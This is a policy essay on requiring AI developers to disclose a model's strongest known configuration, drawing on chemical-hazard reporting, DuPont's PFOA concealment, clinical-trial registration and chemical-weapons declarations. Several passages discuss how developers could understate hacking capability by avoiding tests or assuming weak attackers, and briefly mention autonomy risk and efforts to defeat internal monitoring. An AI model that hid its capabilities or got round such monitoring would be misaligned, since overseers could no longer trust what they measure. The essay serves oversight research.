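Regulators can measure a car's exhaust themselves, but they depend on a company to hand over its unpublished toxicity studies. Some laws therefore require firms or governments to declare what they know. American chemical companies must report signs that a substance is dangerous, the sponsors of many drug trials must post the results, and countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention must list their chemical weapons. These requirements have led firms to disclose thousands of studies and countries to destroy large stockpiles of weapons. But in the worst cases of concealment, outsiders had to find what firms or governments had left out.

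### When a chemical company must report a hazard

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes an industrial chemical to tell the EPA "immediately" about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that the provision responded to concerns that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, and gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

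The threshold for reporting a chemical hazard to the EPA is deliberately low. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) states that preliminary data can be reportable and that a company shouldn't wait for a full risk assessment. The company considers how serious the effect is and how likely people are to be exposed, but the more serious the effect, the less exposure matters. If an animal study finds a significant increase in tumours, the company should report it without weighing it against other evidence, even if the chemical is still in development and the company believes nobody is exposed to it.

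A similar rule would close a gap in American state AI laws, because Heron's developer would have to report that Heron is excellent at hacking even if only trusted employees could use that ability.

The EPA originally interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days, and EPA (2003) extended this to 30 calendar days. The same guidance treats a company as having information once any officer or employee capable of appreciating its significance has it. It also counts information that a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to have, so a company can't safely leave its own studies unread. According to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, the people who manage a company's reporting can be personally liable under civil or criminal law. If the company has no internal reporting procedure, all its officers and employees remain individually responsible.

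The test of who can appreciate the information's significance would be harder to apply to AI. A toxicologist knows that a tumour matters, but an engineer who improves Heron's debugging may not consider whether the change also makes it better at hacking. The developer would need to pass such results to someone who would consider that.

### A more precise trigger for pesticides

The pesticide rules also set a 30-day deadline for most studies, but they define more precisely what a company must report. eCFR's *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information* requires a company to report a new toxicity study if, compared with all those already submitted, it shows harm in a different organ or species, at a lower dose, after a shorter exposure, more often, or by a different route.

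This is a useful model for a duty to disclose the strongest known configuration, because the company only has to compare the new result with what the regulator already has, rather than judge whether the overall risk is acceptable. A similar rule could require Heron's developer to report any configuration that completes a hacking task not completed in any earlier filing, or that completes a previously reported task on a much smaller budget.

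The rules also exempt minor changes. For example, the company needn't report a short-term test just because it finds a lower lethal dose, unless that dose would put the product in a stricter labelling category. For some wildlife studies, the company must report a drop in the harmful level only if the level falls by at least half.

Companies can't avoid reporting by leaving a study unfinished. After completing the testing and a preliminary analysis, a company has up to 90 days to finish the final analysis before the results become reportable, or up to a year if the testing took more than 90 days. If serious harm appears during a study, the company must report it within 30 days of learning of it. To discard a result as a mistake, a company needs every author it can reasonably contact to acknowledge the error in writing.

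### Companies that don't test have nothing to report

Requiring a company to report what it knows doesn't make it find out more. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) describes how the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act left most chemicals untested. Manufacturers didn't have to supply toxicity data on the roughly 60,000 chemicals already on the market. The EPA could issue a rule requiring tests, but it usually had to show first that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without test results. By 2009 it had required tests on only about 200 existing chemicals. Creager quotes the legal scholar Mary Lyndon's observation that a product can benefit from ignorance of its toxicity.

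AI developers would have a similar incentive to avoid testing for dangerous abilities. Their incentive is weaker in one respect, because they profit from discovering that a model can do more, while a chemical company rarely profits from discovering that its product is toxic. Heron's developer would keep looking for stronger configurations for coding and research, even if it stopped testing them on cyberattacks. A disclosure duty would therefore work better alongside a minimum standard of testing, such as the one in the EU's code.

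### An amnesty for late reports

By 1991 the EPA's enforcement cases suggested that some companies were wrongly discounting worrying studies and keeping them in their files. Companies complained that the high penalties for late reports discouraged them from checking those files. The EPA responded with a one-time audit programme. Companies that searched their files and submitted overdue studies would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. A company official had to certify that the final report was true, accurate and complete. The EPA warned companies that didn't join that it would actively pursue violations.

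The original terms treated every late study as a violation. After hearing from the industry, the EPA softened them in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991). A participating company no longer had to admit breaking the law, and all its late studies together would count as one earlier violation in any future case. The EPA also gave companies more time and promised them a guide based on about 150 past reports.

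The agency said it didn't want companies to respond with a "data dump", but the cap on payments encouraged one. At $6,000 per study, a company reached the $1 million cap with its 167th study and could submit the rest for free.

According to the EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*, 123 companies took part in the programme and submitted about 10,500 reports. That was more than half of the 19,250 the EPA received under section 8(e) between 1977 and November 2013. Some companies probably submitted studies that showed no hazard, to be safe, but the total still suggests that they had left a great deal unreported under the ordinary duty.

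The EPA had planned a second phase for data on environmental contamination, such as polluted groundwater. Companies had questioned the existing guidance on such data, so in June 1991 the agency suspended that guidance and began writing a replacement. The revisions became so extensive that the EPA decided to apply them only to future reports. It ended the programme in 1996 without the second phase and published the new guidance in 2003. An amnesty for AI developers would need clear definitions before it opened, especially of "configuration".

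Reports are now fairly cheap to file. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* estimates that 35 companies or other respondents send 552 a year, and that each report takes about 50 hours and costs about $5,000. The agency initially screens every report, but this screening isn't a risk assessment and doesn't include other data on the chemical. EPA acknowledged that it had left more than 3,300 reports from 2019 to 2021 unpublished because of limited resources. An AI regulator would deal with far fewer companies, but interpreting one filing could take much longer if officials had to rerun the tests.

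### DuPont's twenty-year delay

DuPont began using PFOA, a synthetic chemical, in 1951 to make Teflon-related products at a West Virginia factory. In 1981 it obtained blood data from pregnant workers and their babies showing that the chemical crossed the placenta. Later in the decade it found PFOA in local drinking water at levels above its own safety guideline. It reported neither finding to the EPA at the time.

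DuPont joined the audit programme and settled its case under it in October 1996, still without handing over the 1981 data. The following May, the EPA asked for known toxicological information about PFOA under the factory's waste permit. DuPont's reply a month later again omitted the data. The EPA received the data in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents through a class action over contaminated drinking water.

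The EPA filed its first complaint in 2004 and settled in December 2005. Granta Nakayama, the agency's head of enforcement, explained the terms in a memo (Nakayama 2005, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*). The 1981 data alone could in theory have led to a penalty of $183.8 million, depending on how a judge resolved two disputes.

| How the judge might have ruled | Maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 data |
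|---|---|
| Full daily penalty for the whole delay | $183.8 million |
| Full daily penalty, but only for the five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| One-thirtieth of the daily penalty for the whole delay, because the omission hadn't directly disrupted the EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| Claim brought too late | Nothing |

DuPont was prepared to argue that the data only confirmed what it had already reported from animal studies. The EPA considered the data highly significant because it had no other human evidence that PFOA passed from mother to fetus. A reporting trigger like the pesticide rule's, which covers effects in a new species, might have weakened DuPont's argument.

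The audit programme was an amnesty meant to bring in old information, but it weakened the EPA's claim about drinking water by giving DuPont a possible defence for withholding some of that information. The EPA had suspended its guidance on contamination during those years and had sent companies waivers and amendments. The judge said she had "great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and Nakayama thought the agency might recover nothing on the claim.

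DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects to settle eight alleged violations. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that the company did not admit guilt or liability. The penalty was the largest the EPA had obtained through its administrative process, but less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 data. The case may still have influenced other companies. Nakayama reported a significant increase in section 8(e) reports after the EPA filed its first complaint.

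A twenty-year-old toxicity study is still useful because the chemical hasn't changed, but a filing about an AI model can be out of date within months, so even a much shorter delay could make it worthless. A thirty-day delay might be reasonable for a model the developer is still testing, but too long for one it planned to release the following week.

### Posting the results of clinical trials

Drug companies have a different reason to hide the results of failed trials, which make their products look less effective. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to post the results of many trials, good or bad, on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months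 of its primary completion date, which is roughly when they finish collecting data on the main outcome.

Registration distinguishes this system from section 8(e), under which the EPA had no advance notice of DuPont's blood tests. When a trial is registered, the public can see that it exists before anyone knows the result, so a missing result is easy to notice.

Compliance has been excellent in some groups of trials. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind neuropsychiatric drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2005 and 2014. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 of the later ones. Publication also became more complete and accurate. Of 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 remained unpublished and 7 appeared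 with a misleading interpretation. All six such trials under the new law were published, only one of them with a misleading interpretation, though six is a very small sample.

Sponsors of these trials were seeking approval for a drug, so they had a strong reason to satisfy the FDA. Reporting looks worse in broader samples. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were legally due. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of them by the deadline and for 64% in total. An earlier study, *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability of clinical trials*, found results for only 73 of 243 sampled trials, but the law didn't cover all of them.

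According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the FDA couldn't enforce the reporting duty until a 2016 rule allowed it to issue fines. The fines can exceed $10,000 a day, but the FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021 and hadn't fined anyone by then. A lack of evidence doesn't explain the delay, since anyone can look up an overdue trial.

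The law also leaves out many studies. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the duty doesn't apply to most of the more than 500,000 studies in the database, including phase 1 drug trials, the earliest tests in people. Few sponsors post results voluntarily. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials without results more than 395 days after completion, about 90% of those it considered due. It counted only four of them as required to report under American law. That count was probably too low, because it left out older trials to which a court ruling had extended the duty in February 2020.

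An AI developer could register its formal tests for dangerous abilities in the same way, before knowing the scores. A regulator would then notice if the developer never reported a test of Heron in its research scaffold. But a clinical trial takes months and has a written plan, while an AI developer can run thousands of automated tests in a week. Registering all of them would be impractical, and an engineer might find a much stronger configuration without running a formal test.

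### Declaring chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines declarations with inspections. Within 30 days of joining, a country must declare its chemical weapons, where it keeps them and where it made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared sites, compare what they find with the declaration and watch the country destroy the weapons. Member states also declare civilian factories that handle certain chemicals above set quantities, and the OPCW inspects a selection of these each year.

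These visits can show that a declaration is accurate, but not that it's complete. The Convention lets any member that suspects a secret site demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, almost anywhere in another member's territory. No member did so in the Convention's first 25 years, probably because making an accusation is politically damaging and the inspectors might find nothing.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 an international operation had removed all of them from the country. In one sense the declaration was a success, because Syria could no longer use those chemicals.

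But the OPCW soon doubted that the list was complete. From 2014, a special team compared it with documents, interviews and samples. Inspectors found traces of sarin and VX, another nerve agent, at a military research site where Syria hadn't declared any. Syria repeatedly changed its account and amended the declaration more than a dozen times. In April 2017, almost three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

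When President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved seven. The new government promised to cooperate, and the OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in the weapons programme. Inspectors had established over ten years of questioning that the declaration was wrong, but they had no realistic chance of finding out what was missing until the government changed.

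Syria also shows the limits of listing dangerous items. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical used to treat water, so countries don't normally have to declare it. The Convention bans its use as a weapon, but OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had dropped it on towns. Similarly, the scaffold that lets Heron repair a company's software might also let it attack someone else's. A disclosure duty based on results in named tasks would cover more than a list of forbidden tools.

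AI configurations would be harder to trace than chemical weapons in some ways. Nerve agents leave residues, and inspectors can compare the chemicals a country bought with the weapons it declared. A configuration leaves only digital records, which a company can delete, and its engineers can take a scaffold apart and rebuild it within minutes. But a government has more power over a company on its own territory than the OPCW had over Syria. It can demand records, question employees under oath and prosecute people who lie.

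Each correction to Syria's declaration was a reason for suspicion, because the stockpile should already have been on record. Heron's developer, however, would keep finding stronger configurations in the normal course of its work, so an honest filing would need frequent updates. If the regulator treated every update as evidence of an earlier lie, the developer would have a good reason to stop sending them.

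## Can the most capable configuration be defined?

A developer can declare its most capable configuration only if the law clearly defines that phrase. The obvious definition is the best possible set-up, which nobody can find. Several narrower definitions would work, but each covers different configurations and leaves developers different ways around it.

### The obvious definition

Let *C* be the set of configurations that the law allows into the comparison. Let *s*(*c*, *t*) be the score that configuration *c* would average on task *t* over many runs, and cost(*c*, *t*) what a run costs. The most capable configuration for task *t* within budget *b* is then:

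*c*\*(*t*, *b*) = the *c* in *C* with the highest *s*(*c*, *t*), provided that cost(*c*, *t*) ≤ *b*

For Heron, *t* might be breaking into a simulated company network and *b* might be $100.

This formula still leaves lawmakers some choices. One is how to count one-off costs. Fine-tuning Heron for $1 million would far exceed a $100 budget if the law charged it all to a single task, but it would add only $1 per task if spread over a million tasks. Another choice is whether *C* includes configurations with human help. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends allowing such help when measuring the upper limit of what agents can do, because obstacles such as CAPTCHAs can stop an agent without showing how skilled it is. A criminal could solve a CAPTCHA for Heron, so a definition that excluded human help would understate the danger.

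### Different tasks have different winners

The formula can give a different answer for each task. The table shows some of the scores from OpenAI's system card, or safety document, for its GPT-5.6 models (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA sequences that beat those of a free design tool | 13.8% | 16.5% | 13.7% |
| Deciding which of five proteins bind to a target (four tries) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
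| Hacking challenges | Lower than Sol | Not reported | 96.7% |

GPT-5.5-pro had the best score on DNA design and the worst on proteins. Its lead on DNA may be partly luck, since the gap is under three points on a test of 550 tasks. But developers also expect the strongest version of a model to differ by task. To find out how dangerous one of their models could become, OpenAI researchers trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

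With several tasks, it makes more sense to look for configurations that no other configuration dominates. One configuration *dominates* another if it costs no more, scores at least as well on every task, and does better on at least one of these measures. The undominated configurations form what economists call a Pareto frontier. In Starace's experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a scaffold that planned before acting was both the cheapest and the most accurate of the 15 combinations on the harder questions, so it dominated the rest. On the easier questions it was still the cheapest but not the most accurate, so at least one other combination was also undominated.

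The undominated set is usually much smaller than the full set. If a developer tested 1,000 configurations at the same cost, and their scores on two tasks were unrelated, about 7 would be undominated on average. Adding a third unrelated task would raise that to about 29. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the set smaller.

A list of the winners on each task can omit a good all-rounder. Suppose one of Heron's configurations came second at finding flaws, writing exploits and avoiding detection. If each task had a different winner, this configuration would be undominated but wouldn't appear on the list, even though it might be the best at a complete attack. The named tasks should therefore include some complete attacks as well as their separate steps.

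A combination of models can also outperform every model in it. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models from nine companies on 16 benchmarks. The best single model for each benchmark averaged 82.4%. Sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly would have raised the average to 88.8%. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes perfect knowledge of which model to choose. Most of the team also works for Martian, which sells software for making such choices. Even so, an outsider could build something stronger by combining Heron with a rival's model, and Heron's developer may never have tested that combination.

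### The winner depends on the budget

If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and a perfect checker picks out the successes, ten attempts produce at least one success 40% of the time, and a hundred attempts do so 99% of the time. Given enough attempts, any configuration with some chance of success approaches a 100% success rate, so a definition of "most capable" without a budget can't rank configurations.

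A ranking based on single attempts can also be misleading. Suppose one scaffold lets Heron succeed 20% of the time at $10 per attempt, and a simpler one lets it succeed 5% of the time at $1 per attempt. The first is four times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the same $10 buys ten attempts with the second, for a 40% chance of at least one success.

These figures assume that attempts are independent. If Heron averages 5% because it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, a hundred attempts will still solve only 5% of the tasks.

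They also assume a perfect checker, which many tasks lack. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer instead of its best one, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept correct answers once they reached them.

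The same team also found the budget at which ten short attempts overtook one long attempt that used the same total number of tokens. The crossover came at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until 5 to 10 million on Terminal-Bench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. A developer that tested only at 1 million tokens would therefore choose the wrong configuration for a larger budget on some tasks.

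No budget is obviously large enough to show a model's full capability. On AISI's shorter hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets instead of just one. A law could approximate this by naming a few budgets, such as $10, $1,000 and $100,000 per task.

### Nobody can search every configuration

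Suppose Heron has three checkpoints, five scaffolds, ten optional tools, four effort settings and six possible token limits. That makes 368,640 combinations. At $10 per run, roughly the average in AISI's hacking tests, running each combination once on 100 tasks would cost about $370 million. This doesn't include different prompts, which are unlimited in number.

A developer can therefore test only a small part of *C*, so the best performance it finds is a lower bound on the best performance in all of *C*. OpenAI describes its own GPT-5.6 results in the same way.

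A model's true maximum capability can be far higher than tests show. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a published benchmark. With Project Naptime, a scaffold built by another team, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. They conclude that tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. That is logically correct, but if skilled people search for a long time and find no higher capability, their failure is still some evidence of a limit.

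How close the lower bound is to the true value depends on the effort put into finding it, which can vary even within one study. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research and less on the others.

### The best recorded score is partly luck

A wide search can also make the winning configuration look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 50 configurations that each solve half of all possible tasks, and gives each one its own random set of 100 tasks. A score on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so some configurations will score above 50% by chance. The highest of the 50 scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors, or 11 points, too high, so the winner will appear to solve about 61% of tasks.

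In practice, developers usually run every configuration on the same tasks. An unusually easy set then raises all the scores together, which doesn't help one configuration overtake another. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to between 5 and 6 points.

Public leaderboards show less inflation than that. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated inflation of 0.09 to 3.86 points for the top entries on 14 benchmarks. The estimate was 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. That leaderboard's 173 entries include scaffolds as well as models, so they are close to configurations in the sense used here. The inflation is small partly because the test has more tasks and all entries are scored on the same ones, and partly because most entries are too weak to win by luck.

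But even 0.9 points is enough to make the ranking uncertain. Xu and colleagues couldn't reliably separate the top 13 entries. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. If a developer had to report every new best score, many of its reports could reflect only noise. The problem is worse for safety tests, which are often much smaller. One of OpenAI's biology tests has only 60 questions, and OpenAI thought chance might explain why GPT-5.5 outscored all three GPT-5.6 models on it.

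The simplest remedy is to retest the top-scoring configuration on new tasks. A hundred new tasks would remove the inflation, although the new score would still have a standard error of about 5 points. Making the original test longer is much less efficient. In the example with 50 configurations, the developer would need about 12,600 tasks to reduce the inflation from 11 points to 1.

Luck matters less when the question is whether a configuration can do something at all. If Heron breaks into a realistic test network once, without cheating, that run proves the configuration can do it, even if nobody knows how often it would succeed. For the most dangerous tasks, a law could therefore require developers to report which ones a configuration has ever completed, as well as its average score.

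### Five workable definitions

A regulator could avoid the impossible search by limiting which configurations count.

| Definition | Configurations compared | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest on sale | Every product and setting that customers can use | Tests of the products, which outsiders can repeat |
| Strongest used internally | Everything that staff use in their work | Usage logs, computing bills and interviews |
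| Strongest known | Everything the developer has tested | The developer's test records |
| Strongest found after a prescribed effort | Whatever a search of a fixed size turns up | Records of the search and a retest on fresh tasks |
| Strongest that a specified attacker could build | Everything within the attacker's skills, money and access | An attempt to build it with the same resources |

The strongest configuration on sale is the easiest to check, but "on sale" is ambiguous when customers get different levels of access. In September 2026, OpenAI published hacking results for its Astra model and noted that they reflected special "Daybreak Blue" access, not the default product. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only verified defenders can use, scored 39.5% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with about 26% for the standard GPT-5.5. A developer could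 exploit this ambiguity by offering its strongest version only under private contracts.

The developer could also sell a stronger setting without measuring it. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with parallel computing power. OpenAI considered its safety results for the ordinary setting a good enough guide to the pro setting and didn't repeat the tests. The definition also becomes outdated as public scaffolds improve, because a customer who puts Heron in a better one gets a stronger system even though the developer's products haven't changed.

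The strongest configuration used internally would include Heron's research agent, but outsiders can't easily tell that such a system exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators learn about released products from users, researchers and competitors, none of whom see internal systems. A developer could call its best agent an experiment and claim that nobody "uses" it. It might also have no hacking score for an agent that staff use only for research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers broadly describe how the abilities of their internal models differ from those of public ones, which would be less precise but easier. A definition based on internal use should keep up fairly well with public scaffolds, because engineers have good reason to adopt one that makes their own work faster.

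The strongest known configuration covers more than either of these, since it includes helpful-only versions and abandoned prototypes as long as someone tested them. A developer could game the definition by avoiding tests altogether, as chemical companies could, by testing dangerous tasks only on small budgets, or by leaving good results from informal experiments out of its records.

A developer would also have a reason not to test a better scaffold published by an outsider, because the scaffold would count only once the developer had tested it. The law could address this by requiring the developer to rerun any published result that beats its own best result by a set margin.

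A prescribed effort would deal with the incentive not to test. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, provide a precise version of this idea:

*θ*(*B*) = E[*μ*(*W*, *â*(*B*))]

Here *B* is the budget for the search, *â*(*B*) is the configuration that the search returns, *W* is a fresh task and *μ* is the average score on it. E means the average over all the ways the search and the fresh task could turn out. So *θ*(*B*) is the score a developer should expect on new tasks if it searches with budget *B* and uses the configuration it finds. A developer can estimate this, unlike the true maximum, but a direct estimate requires running the whole search several times. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose takes less computation because it starts from a fixed shortlist after the search has ended, so it doesn't measure how much the search itself might vary.

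The law might set *B* at, for example, two engineers for three weeks and $500,000 of computing power. A developer that wanted a low score could assign inexperienced engineers or spend the money on variants it knew were poor. As public scaffolds improved, the same effort would produce a stronger result, so the developer would have to repeat the search from time to time. Engineer-weeks will also become a poor measure of effort if AI agents take over the tuning.

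The attacker-based definition comes closest to what a regulator worries about. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) applied it to gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was about to release for download. OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least $1 million for computing power, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker themselves, using the company's best training methods to make the model stop refusing and to produce the separate versions for biology and hacking.

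Both versions did worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. The team also had many copies of the model answer each biology question and took the most common answer, but adding copies didn't improve the score. This is expected without a checker, since the most common answer can easily be wrong.

The result depends heavily on the assumed attacker, so a developer could most easily game this definition by assuming a weak one. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are classified. The EU's code already requires testers to match the skills of likely misusers, but it lets the developer write much of the attacker's description, which a regulator could write instead.

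Of the five definitions, this one responds fastest to outside improvements. Once someone publishes a better scaffold, the imagined attacker has it too, and the developer's last assessment is out of date. That is accurate, but the developer would have to keep track of everyone else's work.

The strongest known configuration is the best basis for a disclosure duty because it is the only one of the five definitions that covers every kind of set-up and can be applied using existing records. Such a duty also needs a minimum standard of testing, which a prescribed effort could supply. The description of an attacker can help a regulator decide how large that effort should be.

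### Is this harder than defining a frontier model?

Lawmakers have struggled with a similar problem in deciding which models to regulate. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Compute is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training. Capability is more closely related to risk, but it is hard to measure and unknown until the model exists.

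California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how difficult the choice was. One version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have covered later models that matched that performance with less compute. After complaints that the bill would hold back innovation, legislators removed this test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded cheaper models even if they exceeded the compute threshold.

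Counting compute also requires deciding what to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should cover compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run that failed. They warn that developers could exploit this ambiguity to keep a model just below the threshold. A budget for running a model raises the same question. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, left the tokens used by the model that graded answers out of their totals. If a law allowed this, a developer could move much of the work into the grader and report a configuration that used fewer tokens than it really did.

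In two respects, though, the strongest known configuration is easier to define than a frontier model. Companies need to know in advance whether they meet the threshold for frontier models, because it decides whether the law applies to them at all. The definition of the strongest configuration affects only what a company already covered by the law must report. The company can work that out afterwards from its records, and a doubtful case might add a page to its filing. The definition also compares configurations with each other instead of with a fixed number, so progress doesn't make it obsolete in the same way.

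The named tasks and budgets would still go out of date. American export controls once defined a supercomputer by how many millions of operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the government had to raise it repeatedly before the measure became useless. A hacking test would likewise become useless for finding the strongest configuration once every new model passed it.

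*Silent Updates* (2026) proposes relying less on such tests by having developers log every change to certain components, including system prompts, tools and inference budgets, whether or not it affected a score. Such a log would be easy to define and would still work when a test went out of date, but it wouldn't show which changes mattered.

Somebody therefore has to keep the tasks and budgets current. In the United States, an agency usually needs several months to several years to change a rule. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Institute for Law & AI's paper illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that the limit should be 1,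 but a court deferred to the department. Today the court would decide for itself which reading was better. "Most capable configuration" is much vaguer, so a law that used the phrase would need to state expressly that the regulator may choose and later change the tasks and budgets.

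## What would a developer have to file, and when?

No published proposal seems to include a form for disclosing a model's strongest known configuration, but several come close. Lawmakers could build most of a workable duty by combining parts of them. They would have to decide who files, which risks the filing covers, what it must contain, what triggers a new one and who can read it.

### Who files, and about which risks?

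Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has proposed two tests for which companies to cover. In May 2026 it wanted to cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), drops the revenue test. It would cover only companies that have spent $100 million on training in the past year and have also trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations.

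The May test would have covered a company that earned $500 million from agents built on someone else's model, but the August test excludes it, even if the company has the best scaffold for that model.

The US Treasury took the opposite approach in October, in a proposed rule that would stop Americans investing in certain foreign AI companies. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that the rule counts agent scaffolds as AI systems and treats a company that extends another company's model as a developer. The rule would also abolish the current compute thresholds, because the Treasury thinks no single measure can now identify advanced models. A filing duty that broad would cover many small software companies, most of which couldn't retrain the underlying model or switch off its safeguards. It seems better to put the duty on the company that trained the model and require it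 to report what it learns about other people's scaffolds. Regulators would then not learn about good scaffolds that customers keep to themselves.

ARI would have developers address five risks: weapons of mass destruction (including explosives), hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and autonomy (misalignment and loss of control). A configuration filing needs named tasks with scores, which are easier to find for some of these risks than for others. For hacking, the test server shows whether the attack worked. For AI research, Charnock and colleagues suggest the existing benchmarks RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but warn that the best models may soon score too high on both for the results to be informative.

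Manipulation is much harder to test, since nobody can run an experiment in which a model tries to sway a real election. The risk from autonomy depends partly on what a model tends to do, and the most skilled configuration isn't necessarily the one most likely to escape control. A first version of the disclosure requirement could reasonably cover only hacking, weapons and AI research.

### What existing proposals would put in the filing

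Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed list. They pose fifteen questions about models that do privileged work inside a company, in four categories.

| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on a few benchmarks; the share of internal computing that runs on these models; broad differences from public models in areas such as hacking |
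| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how staff have tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which worrying behaviours staff watch for; how often the company reviews its rules |

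Since companies may balk at all fifteen, the paper puts four first, chosen because they would be useful to outsiders and cost developers little:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
2. Broadly, how do the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
3. What safety mitigations are in place?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

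Only the second concerns what the models can do. Heron's developer could answer it by writing that its research agent is considerably better at hacking than the paid agent. That would disclose more than any American state now requires, but an official couldn't tell whether "considerably" meant a few more successful attacks or ten times as many.

Answers to the full list would reveal parts of a configuration, such as how the internal model relates to the released one and which safeguards apply. But a developer could answer all fifteen questions and report its benchmark scores without naming the scaffold, tools or budget per task that produced them.

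Charnock and colleagues also admit that outsiders would struggle to verify such a report without access to the models and the systems around them, so a developer could understate the risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because written claims can embarrass a company later. That seems too hopeful, given that DuPont's omissions came to light only because a lawyer obtained its files.

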